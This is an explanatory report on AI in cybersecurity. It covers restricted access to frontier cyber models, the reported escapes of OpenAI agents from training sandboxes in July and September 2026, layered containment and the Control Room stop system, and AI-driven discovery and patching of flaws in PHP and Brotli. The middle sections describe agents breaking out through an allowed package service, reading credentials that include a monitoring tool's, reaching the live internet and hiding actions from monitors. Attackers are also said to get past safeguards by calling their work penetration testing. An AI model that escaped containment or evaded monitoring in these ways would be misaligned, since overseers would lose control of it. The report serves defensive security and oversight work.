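Developers can also reduce the harm refusals do by placing fewer restrictions on people they have checked. Mythos 5 is available only to partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Robelk1's *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops* includes a copy of Anthropic's home page, which announces an expansion of the project on 2 June 2026 to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. After the suspension, the government also helped decide who regained access to the model, and at the end of June Anthropic was still working with the government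 to restore access for more US and international partners.

OpenAI's plan to open GPT-6 Astra's most advanced security abilities first to a small group of testers follows the same approach.

These programmes address the main weakness of classifiers, because the developer knows who is asking before any request arrives. A penetration testing company can sign a contract, name its staff and show that its clients have given permission. This is much better evidence than a claim in a prompt, though some dishonest applicants will still get through.

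But most defenders are not on the list. The freelancer working for the bookshop is unlikely to become a Glasswing partner, even though the bookshop's server needs protection as much as a large company's does. Large organisations with their own security teams get the better model, while she gets the public one, which may refuse the work she needs.

Extending access to more people would help her but increase the chance of a leak. If each of 150 organisations has a 1% chance per year of losing a working credential, the chance that at least one does is

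$$1-0.99^{150}\approx 78\%.$$

Someone who steals a trusted-access credential faces fewer safeguards than an ordinary user. Developers therefore need to watch trusted accounts at least as closely as public ones and be able to cancel a credential quickly. Trusted access makes the most sense when the developer can limit it further, for example to systems the customer owns.

### Models that nobody can restrict

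None of these measures works on an open-weight model that an attacker has already downloaded, as Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Underground markets also sell jailbroken and custom models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

Many attackers have already switched to models with weaker safeguards. In the ARTEX installations that the FBI analysed, DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice. The FBI attributes this to their ability, their low cost, and the lack of any visible safeguards once the user describes the work as penetration testing. This is some evidence that other companies' safeguards deter attackers, although price might explain part of the preference. It also means attackers can steal data from banks without the most capable models.

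In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, security journalist Tom Uren says he thinks open-weight models have settled the argument over restricting Mythos. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren takes this warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities away from attackers.

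His own evidence is more mixed. It includes a safety evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. According to Lawfare, Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The restrictions on Mythos and Astra are mainly meant to control those abilities.

Hacktron, a security company, found a similar gap in October. An exploit for the PHP flaw rarely works on a second target without changes, because memory layout differs between servers. The leading closed models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, but the open-weight models it tested never did. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow, so the restrictions probably delay the most difficult attacks by months and do much less against the kind that ARTEX already automates.

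## Building test environments that contain capable agents

OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox in July 2026 through a package service that the sandbox's rules let them contact. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the service had flaws that nobody knew about. Engineers building test environments for capable agents therefore have to assume that some part will fail, and plan for what an agent could reach when it does. This matters most during training because, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

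### Six layers around an agent

A company that wants to know whether its new agent could break into the bookshop's server might build a copy of the server, switch off the filters that would block hacking, and let the agent attack the copy.

A process sandbox, commonly a container, limits what the programs started by an agent's commands can access. If a test involves only one folder, the container can restrict the programs to that folder, so they can't read the files of other tests on the same machine. But containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles requests for files, memory and devices. Containment therefore depends on the agent being unable to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

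A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that breaks out of its container and takes over this kernel still controls only the simulated computer, because software called a hypervisor separates it from the physical server. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes OpenAI's Linux design as a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. The virtual machine's protection depends on the hypervisor having no exploitable flaw, and on agents on the same server being unable to affect each other through shared hardware.

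A network boundary surrounds the servers. Its firewalls block every connection except those to approved destinations, so an agent with full control of its virtual machine still can't reach the company's other systems. This works only if the firewall rules are correct, the agent can't change them, and the approved destinations are secure.

The company also has to keep credentials away from the agent, which could otherwise log in to other systems without an exploit. This assumes staff know where every working credential is, including copies in old files.

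Logging lets people notice that another layer has failed and work out what happened, provided that the agent can't alter the records and somebody reads them in time. It doesn't block anything itself. Before July, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the break-in.

Finally, someone needs the power to stop a run, to limit how long a failure lasts. The off switch has to work even if the agent controls the machines around it, and staff have to be willing to use it. OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity in June to the right test but let the test continue.

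### What an agent can reach through other services

In the bookshop test, the network boundary might let the sandbox contact three internal services and nothing else:

```
agent's sandbox --> package service --> the internet
agent's sandbox --> log collector   --> records of every other test
agent's sandbox --> login service   --> every system that accepts its logins
```

The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet. But if the agent takes over the package service, it can send requests from there, and the firewall will let them through. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that if a program can take over a destination on its allowlist (the list of permitted destinations), it can also reach everything that destination can reach.

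This can be written as a formula. Let $D(x)$ be the set of systems that $x$ may contact directly, and let $C$ be the set of services that the agent can take over. The agent's full reach from $x$ is then

$$R(x)=D(x)\cup\bigcup_{s\,\in\,D(x)\cap C}R(s).$$

If the agent can't take over any service, it can reach only the systems on the allowlist. Each service it can take over also lets it reach everything that service may contact, and any of those systems it can take over extends its reach further. Engineers can look up the permitted connections in their firewall rules, but they don't know which services the agent can take over, because that depends on flaws nobody has found yet. The safest course is to restrict the services' connections as strictly as the sandbox's.

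GitLab recommends that the package service connect only to the package sites it serves, so that an agent controlling it can't reach the whole internet. The service should also refuse requests that aren't needed to download packages, such as administrative commands. Its normal traffic varies little, so bulk uploads or long connections are easy to spot. GitLab also recommends that any internal service an untrusted program can contact be secured as if it faced the public internet. The advice applies to ordinary software companies too, since their automated systems for building and testing code often run untrusted programs behind an allowlist.

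### Least privilege and independent controls

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its job needs. The sandbox's login to the package service should allow downloads but not uploads, so that an agent can't use it to leave files for other agents. The login should also work for only one test. If it turns up somewhere unexpected, staff can then tell which test it came from and cancel it without interrupting the others. OpenAI could do neither when many separate runs shared one login.

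Separate layers can still fail together if they rely on the same account or service. In the bookshop test, the administrators of the firewall, the logs and the stop switch might all sign in through the login service. An agent that took over this service could sign in as any of them and then open the firewall, delete the logs and disable the switch. Something similar is possible in practice, since the credentials OpenAI's agents read in July included some belonging to its monitoring tool.

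Engineers can look for such weaknesses by listing what each layer depends on and checking for items that layers share. To separate the layers in this example, the company could give the firewall its own administrator accounts, send logs to storage that accepts new records but no changes, and run the stop switch on machines the sandbox can't contact. This makes the environment harder to run, and each extra system may have its own flaws.

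### OpenAI's changes from July to October

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required a lightweight virtual machine for every job in its research sandbox service. At first it blocked all outgoing connections from these jobs, and it later removed the package service from the sandboxes. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack.

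OpenAI's new design puts two separate network controls around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Programs and services inside should be unable to change their own network limits. OpenAI has also cut back standing privileges, the rights an account holds all the time, and is adding decoys that raise an alarm if anything accesses them.

The company is also trying to make agents less likely to try to escape the sandbox. It is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken or impossible task and then stopping safely or asking for help. This could reduce escape attempts, but the sandbox still has to withstand those that remain.

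OpenAI also moved the training of its most advanced models to what it calls an offline world, where agents practise searching and browsing on saved and indexed copies of a large number of real web pages. The agents keep their browsers, coding tools and computer-use tools, but may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. Huxiu notes that researchers had already built similar environments, such as WebArena.

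OpenAI was already using the offline environment on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened the environment, and resumed on 1 October, still without live internet access. The escape shows that an offline policy can fail if the network settings that enforce it are wrong.

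### How quickly staff can stop a run

OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When the company ran its new monitors on the records of the July incident, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point at which the agents had escaped. The September result is better evidence that the monitors work, because OpenAI didn't know in advance what they would have to find.

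Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a most-severe alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake that responders made in June.

A system called Control Room, announced in November, carries out the decision. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job gets an identification number from Control Room.
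2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has stopped the job, the engine refuses, and the agent can't produce another word or command.

OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because researchers often change the code of their own jobs, but every job has to use the engine. If Control Room fails, the engine rejects all requests. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, this rule covered frontier research first, and OpenAI was about to extend it to other work. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

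A stop takes effect within 35 seconds, enough time for the agents to take one or two more actions at the July attack's average pace of about 160 an hour. Deciding to stop them usually takes longer. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. At the same pace, the agents could take about 160 actions in that hour. Refusing further output doesn't end programs the agents have already started, so staff may still have to shut down the machines.

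### Changes at other companies

Much less is public about other developers' test environments. Anthropic recently turned off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Anthropic and Meta had reported that their models hacked real systems during tests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* connects all those incidents to testing by the outside company Irregular, which has begun to publish detailed reports on the causes.

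A rule for internal evaluations wouldn't have prevented incidents at an outside tester. In the Irregular test that involved OpenAI's models, internet access was already forbidden. Developers therefore also need to check the environments of the companies they hire. A simple check is to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the agent starts, and again after every change.

### Using agents to test the boundaries

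During the September pause, OpenAI assigned teams of agents to search its research environments for escape routes, so that it could close those routes before a model in training found them. The agents ran on OpenAI's most capable cyber models and used hundreds of billions of tokens.

The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services. Some of these let them escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet or communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections to services for measurements, logs and logins. Business Standard reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services, so the connections that let staff monitor the agents also gave the agents possible ways out.

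OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network limits and added monitoring for hidden communication. It also reported flaws to the makers of the affected software and contributed fixes to open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's conclusion that the agents found no way onto the internet that was both trivially easy to use and invisible to its monitors. This narrow claim doesn't rule out a route that is easy but visible, or hidden but difficult. It also relies on the monitors, in which METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations' pilot review earlier in the year found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from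 monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

Huxiu reports that some critics complained the testing agents had too much help. In one group of experiments, most of the agents received hints. Such help is reasonable when the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, but it means the results don't show how often a model would escape unprompted.

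### A safety case for continuing a training run

A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that is still changing, unlike one for a finished product. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

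OpenAI now uses large-scale red-teaming as part of the evidence for these decisions. The table shows one way to arrange the argument, using OpenAI's published evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't easily get out unnoticed | Red-teaming by OpenAI's strongest cyber models | The model in training may become better at hacking than the testers |
| Monitors will notice an escape quickly | The alert in September; the replay of July | A model may find a way to hide its actions |
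| Staff will stop the run in time | The 30-minute rule; Control Room | Agents can do a lot before anyone decides |
| The environment is still as safe as when OpenAI tested it | Continuous red-teaming | A small change in settings can reopen a path |

If the testers get out, the developer repairs the flaw and tests again. If they fail, the result supports the first claim, but only for attackers about as capable as the testers. Suppose a developer tests the sandbox with its best model and then trains a new one for three months. The new model may become better at hacking than the old one, and the original test would then provide little evidence that the sandbox can hold it. The developer could set a limit in advance, for example by pausing training whenever the new model matches the testers on a hacking benchmark, and then use the new model as a tester in a more restricted environment.

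OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Yet by November, Control Room required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Some of the approved cases must therefore fall short of the company's ideal.

OpenAI also judges its own case. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal safety group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Four outside organisations will assess other parts of OpenAI's work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments is mainly a test of the sandboxes or the network,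 so that part of the case still depends mostly on OpenAI's own evidence.

### Slower research and less realistic tests

OpenAI said in August that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, and many jobs involving Astra had yet to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The autumn pause took another 11 days. Control Room adds a smaller risk of delay, because it can malfunction and halt research that has no problems.

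Offline tests are also less realistic. A stored page can't show today's news, and a saved copy of an online shop can't process an order unless someone builds software to imitate the shop. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Tests of hacking ability may be exceptions. AISI's agents could download tools, and an agent that can't may seem less dangerous than it is.

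Agents trained offline might also learn careless habits, because they practise only on copies of websites and have no chance to harm a real one. They may then carry those habits into a product that uses real websites. Nobody has published a test of this for OpenAI's offline world. The company plans to restore wider internet access once its safeguards justify it, but hasn't said what improvement would be enough.

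### Physical separation

The most cautious position is that only an air gap is enough, meaning no network connection between the agents' computers and the outside world. The escapes of July and September both used connections that an air-gapped site wouldn't have had. An air gap also doesn't depend on a long list of firewall rules, any of which may contain a mistake.

Building test environments that contain capable agents would be expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks companies would have to station research teams at data centres around the world and doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. The article also cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who considers sandboxing harder than it sounds but solvable.

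An air gap would also cut off remote staff who watch the logs and stop runs. People on site would have to do this work, or the company would have to add a connection and accept some of the risk the air gap was meant to remove. Even with an air gap, software has to come in and trained models eventually have to go out, and agents inside could still interfere with each other.

Adler's objection is strongest for frontier training, which needs entire data centres. It is weaker for a few especially dangerous tests, such as those that run a strong hacking model with its safeguards off. A company could keep one air-gapped site for these tests and staff it properly. The site would need enough computing power to run the model on site, because a model running elsewhere would need a network connection to send its commands.

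## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents were searching its research environments for escape routes when they found a flaw in Brotli, a compression library from Google that many other programs contain. OpenAI could repair its own systems, but most of the affected machines belonged to other people. AI has made finding such flaws much faster, but getting the repairs onto everyone's machines is still slow, and attackers can use a flaw on any machine that hasn't been repaired.

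### From discovery to installation

Suppose an AI agent finds the flaw in the bookshop's invoice program, which thousands of other shops also use. The table shows what happens to the flaw from discovery to repair.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Reading code, building test tools | Choosing which software to examine |
| Confirm it | Reproducing the fault | Judging whether it matters in practice |
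| Report it privately | Drafting the report | Reviewing it, agreeing on a date for publication |
| Write a patch | Proposing a change to the code | Deciding whether the change suits the program |
| Test the patch | Writing tests, looking for ways around the patch | Checking that nothing else breaks |
| Release it | Little so far | Preparing versions, warning other companies |
| Install it | Finding affected machines | Approving the change, restarting systems |

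AI can save a lot of time in the early steps. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab that covered dozens of entry points into a program. The work took less than a day, and the engineers estimate that it would have taken at least several weeks by hand.

Repairing a flaw can take much longer than finding it, as happened with two flaws in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the PHP Foundation had known about an underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. The security company Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, and one of its researchers identified an exploitable flaw 12 days later, on 11 August. The repair took another 71 days,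 partly because PHP's engine needed major changes, and the patch came out on 21 October.

During such a delay, secrecy is the main protection. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every flaw that an automated system finds, and the company normally reports it in private. The policy sets no deadline by default. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that this is because AI may find more flaws, and more complex ones, which maintainers (the people responsible for a program's code) will need longer to repair properly. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. A deadline puts pressure on a company that would rather ignore a flaw, but a few volunteers with hundreds of reports may be unable to meet it.

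Secrecy is also less dependable if several people are examining the same code with similar AI tools. OpenAI's researchers identified the PHP flaw on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz made its own discoveries. The coalition planned to release the patch on 22 October but brought it forward after details leaked on the 20th. Hacktron reports that Amazon's decoy systems had already recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, and that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details.

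OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage process for handling serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers first confirm the flaw and prepare a fix, then give selected organisations a head start. They next involve governments, then other companies, and help operators after the release. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the example of a hosting company that might use its head start to test a temporary defence. But each new participant could leak the flaw, and OpenAI is still asking how to weigh that risk against the benefit of early warning.

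### Machines that find and patch flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge to test how much of this work machines could do alone. In the 2025 final, automated systems from seven teams had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in copies of real open-source programs. A patch had to remove the flaw and leave the program working.

Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or about 80%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which is very cheap compared with an expert's time, though this isn't the cost per successful repair. The organisers supplied programs that fed test inputs to the code, which spared the systems some preparation. The contest couldn't test whether maintainers would accept the patches.

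Google's agent Big Sleep, from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, found a flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In August 2025, Google announced 20 more flaws that Big Sleep had found and reproduced by itself, though an expert reviewed each report before Google sent it. Google's CodeMender, which writes patches, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the six months to October 2025, also after human review. These figures are over a year old, and newer models are much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but the newer programmes still included human review in 2026.

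### Early access for defenders

Two of those programmes give defenders strong models before the public gets them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners use its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nearly all the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Much of the evidence for the project's success comes from Anthropic, and curl's results with the model were modest.

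OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which began in June 2026, pairs its models with security engineers who work directly with maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week found hundreds of bugs and led to 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. OpenAI says maintainers had accepted dozens of patches. Both organisations run the programme, so neither account is independent.

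Some of OpenAI's other findings are easier to check. One of its models found a flaw in Firefox that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers demonstrate new exploits. OpenAI says five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox withdrew because of the patch. They had presumably been relying on the same flaw. If so, the patch disabled exploits that several skilled people already had.

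The PHP case is also good evidence that models can find serious flaws in heavily used code, because PHP's maintainers confirmed the flaws and Wiz separately found at least one of them (accounts differ on whether it found both). It is weaker evidence that only the newest models could have found them.

### The people who read the reports

Many open-source programs depend on a few maintainers, who are often unpaid. Someone with an AI model can send them a convincing but false report of a software flaw in minutes, and the maintainers may need hours to disprove it.

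Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has complained for years about worthless AI-generated security reports. In July 2025 he estimated that they made up about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year, and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, which would take 60 hours of work if three people spent an hour on each. In January 2026 the curl project announced that it would stop paying for reports, to remove one incentive for sending junk.

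Better models produce fewer false positives (reports of flaws that don't exist or don't matter), but the problem remains. Anthropic's reports on Firefox were all correct, but OpenAI concedes that its strongest models still produce many false positives. In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers therefore check every finding by hand, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* describes curl's agreement to take part as notable.

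This moves the work from maintainers to paid engineers, which helps, but it limits the number of projects the programme can cover. Accurate reports also take time to deal with. If a project receives reports of 20 real flaws a month and can repair 15, its backlog grows by five a month. OpenAI offers maintainers coding tools and API credits as well as reports, so that they can repair more.

### Brotli, a flaw in thousands of copies

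Brotli compresses web pages and other data so that they travel faster, and its decoder restores them on arrival. In some cases, the decoder treated invalid data as incomplete and kept storing new input until it wrote past the end of an eight-byte buffer in memory. An attacker who could send it such data might crash the program, read some of its memory or run code on the machine.

A Google engineer corrected the code on 27 February 2026. iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* reports that his description of the change didn't mention security, and that Google didn't release a version of Brotli containing the correction until October. The delay was not unusual for the project, which had gone two years between its previous two versions, according to Tux Machines' *Google’s Brotli 1.2 Released After Two Years with Faster Compression* (2025). For almost eight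 months, anyone could read the correction, but other programs kept including the flawed version. OpenAI says its security tools recognised that the February change had fixed a vulnerability.

Most of the affected programs still needed separate repairs after Google released new versions, because each contained its own copy of Brotli's decoder. The decoder is small and needs no other libraries, so programmers had copied it into databases, web tools and programming-language software, as OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) explains. The table combines reports from Hacktron and iTnews, including iTnews' *Fixes for Google Brotli flaw arrive for Microsoft .NET, PHP and Linux*.

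| Software | How users get the repair | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers | Install a new version | Available from 21 October, but not for discontinued versions |
| Microsoft's .NET | Install a new version; rebuild any app that carries its own copy | Available from 25 October |
| Amazon's Lambda, which runs customers' code | Amazon updates its servers; some customers must rebuild their own packages | Due to finish by 31 October |
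| Linux distributions | Install a new package | Ready for Debian, Ubuntu and others, but not for Red Hat's main system |
| Desktop apps such as Slack and Signal | Wait for each app's own update | Different for each app |

IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* cites Wiz's finding that 91% of cloud environments contained affected software. Akamai's *Inside Node2Shell* reports that 61% of networks ran vulnerable versions of Node.js. These figures show how many organisations had software to fix, but overstate how many an attacker could break into, because the flaw can be exploited only where a program decodes data that an attacker controls.

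Even a careful administrator could miss a copy of Brotli. @IT's *OSを更新しても防げない 「Brotli」に重大脆弱性、Node.jsに潜む“見えない侵入口”* points out that updating the operating system's copy leaves the one inside Node.js unchanged, and that a running program keeps using the old code until someone restarts it. Rejecting compressed requests protects a server from some attacks, but not from a hostile website that the server contacts.

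Attackers soon tried to use the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as exploited on 27 October. Sweet, a company that sells protection against it, saw attempts in 88% of the environments it monitors, though these did not necessarily succeed, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026), the threat-intelligence company ELLIO confirmed that a public exploit could take control of some vulnerable versions. But when ELLIO replayed one attacker's complete method in its laboratory, the last stage failed all 50 times. Hacktron found few public details of successful attacks.

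### The interval between patch and installation

Attackers can work out an exploit from a public patch by comparing the old code with the new. This used to take enough skill and time that many system owners could install the patch first.

Wiz's figures for the PHP flaws show roughly how fast people patch in an emergency. The number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week. If two thirds of the remaining machines received the patch every week, the share still vulnerable after $t$ weeks would be

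$$S(t)=\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^t.$$

Suppose 100,000 machines have the flaw when the patch comes out. If attackers need four weeks to write an exploit, about 1,200 machines are still vulnerable when they finish, compared with about 85,000 if they need one day. Faster exploit writing therefore leaves far more machines open to attack, even if people patch as quickly as before. In practice, patching usually slows down after the first rush, so 1,200 is probably too low.

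Counting machines is also not enough, because one forgotten server can let an attacker into an organisation. Nearly half of the organisations affected by the PHP flaws still had a vulnerable machine after a week. Some couldn't patch yet because PHP was inside a product they had bought. On 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 such products. It listed 144 as fixed and 218 as vulnerable, and was still investigating 354.

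Home users and small offices can take much longer to install updates. The makers of Plex, a program for sharing films and music, repaired a set of flaws in early August 2026. A researcher described the flaws publicly on 16 October, and about a day later attackers began targeting people who still had not installed the two-month-old update.

Installing an update may not repair the flaw. The Linux project Alpine first installed the wrong version of GitLab, a program for managing code. It then installed a version that should have been safe, but the repair was in a modified copy of the Ruby language that Alpine's installation didn't use. AI could help by checking whether the flawed code is still running, which matters more than the version number.

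Large companies can hire people to close the gap. Bank of America's chief executive said it had taken on 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by advanced AI models, according to Help Net Security's article on Sweet's product. The bookshop can't do this. Patching in a hurry is also risky, and experts suspect it contributed to some of the outages of November 2026.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

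Programmers can avoid part of this race by using a memory-safe language such as Go or Rust, which normally prevents the memory errors that C allows. Brotli's original decoder is written in C. The most widely used Go version contained the same logic mistake, but Go's checks stopped the stray write, so an attacker could crash the program but not take it over.

Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as Google's programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. New code tends to contain more flaws than code that people have tested for years, so changing the language of new code alone can help a lot.

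AI may make converting old code cheaper, though the converted program can contain new mistakes. CodeMender has made a smaller change, adding annotations to parts of the image library libwebp that let the compiler insert checks on memory access. Attackers had used an earlier flaw in the library against iPhones, and Google says these checks would have made that flaw permanently unexploitable.

In formal verification, programmers write an exact description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code matches it. Researchers did this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, but the proof took around 20 person-years. AI could considerably reduce this work by writing proofs, because a simple, trusted program can check them even if the model is unreliable. However, a proof doesn't catch errors in the description itself. If the description of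 the bookshop's invoice program omits the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, the program can match the description and still expose everyone's invoices.

A third measure is to let outsiders reach less code. Microsoft's .NET contained the flawed Brotli decoder, but its main web components didn't decompress Brotli data unless a programmer turned that feature on. Express 5, a popular Node.js framework, decompressed incoming requests by default. Two servers could therefore contain the same flaw while only one was open to attack. This measure takes little effort and works against flaws nobody has found yet, but it can't protect a feature that the public needs to use.

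### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Defenders may have a long-term advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every user. OpenAI reports that it found three flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Google repaired within days of introducing them. OpenAI also expects wide access to capable models to make security work cheaper for defenders, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

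The argument depends partly on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and an attacker spends $1,000 on average to find one. If defenders repair 90 of them, the attacker's cost rises to about $10,000. If some flaws are easier to find than others, defenders who repair the easy ones raise the cost even more. The simultaneous PHP discoveries and the withdrawals from the Firefox contest suggest that both sides often find the same flaws, at least in important programs. But programmers keep adding new code, so the supply of flaws doesn't simply run out.

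Attackers need only one working flaw, and it doesn't have to be new. The Plex attacks used flaws that already had a patch, so finding more flaws first would not have helped those victims. OpenAI says open-weight models are only a few months behind the best models in cyber ability, so defenders have little time to make repairs. A defender's search can also create a danger. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that nobody would ever have learned to exploit the PHP flaws without AI, though this objection is weaker because attackers have similar models.

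The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between kinds of software. Chrome has a large security team and updates automatically for most users, so its defenders may already be gaining. For now, attackers have the advantage against products with hidden copies of old code, versions that no longer receive patches, and small organisations without security staff. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access for organisations that run critical services with few security resources, according to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站：PHP 高危漏洞被修复*. This should help some of them find flaws, but many will also need someone to install the patches.

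OpenAI has suggested permanently scanning the whole internet with a system that either warns the owners of vulnerable machines or repairs the machines itself. It is also asking whether governments and operators should be able to use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. Automatic repair could reach servers that nobody maintains, but a faulty patch could break many of them at once, and anyone who took control of the scanner would have a way into all of them.
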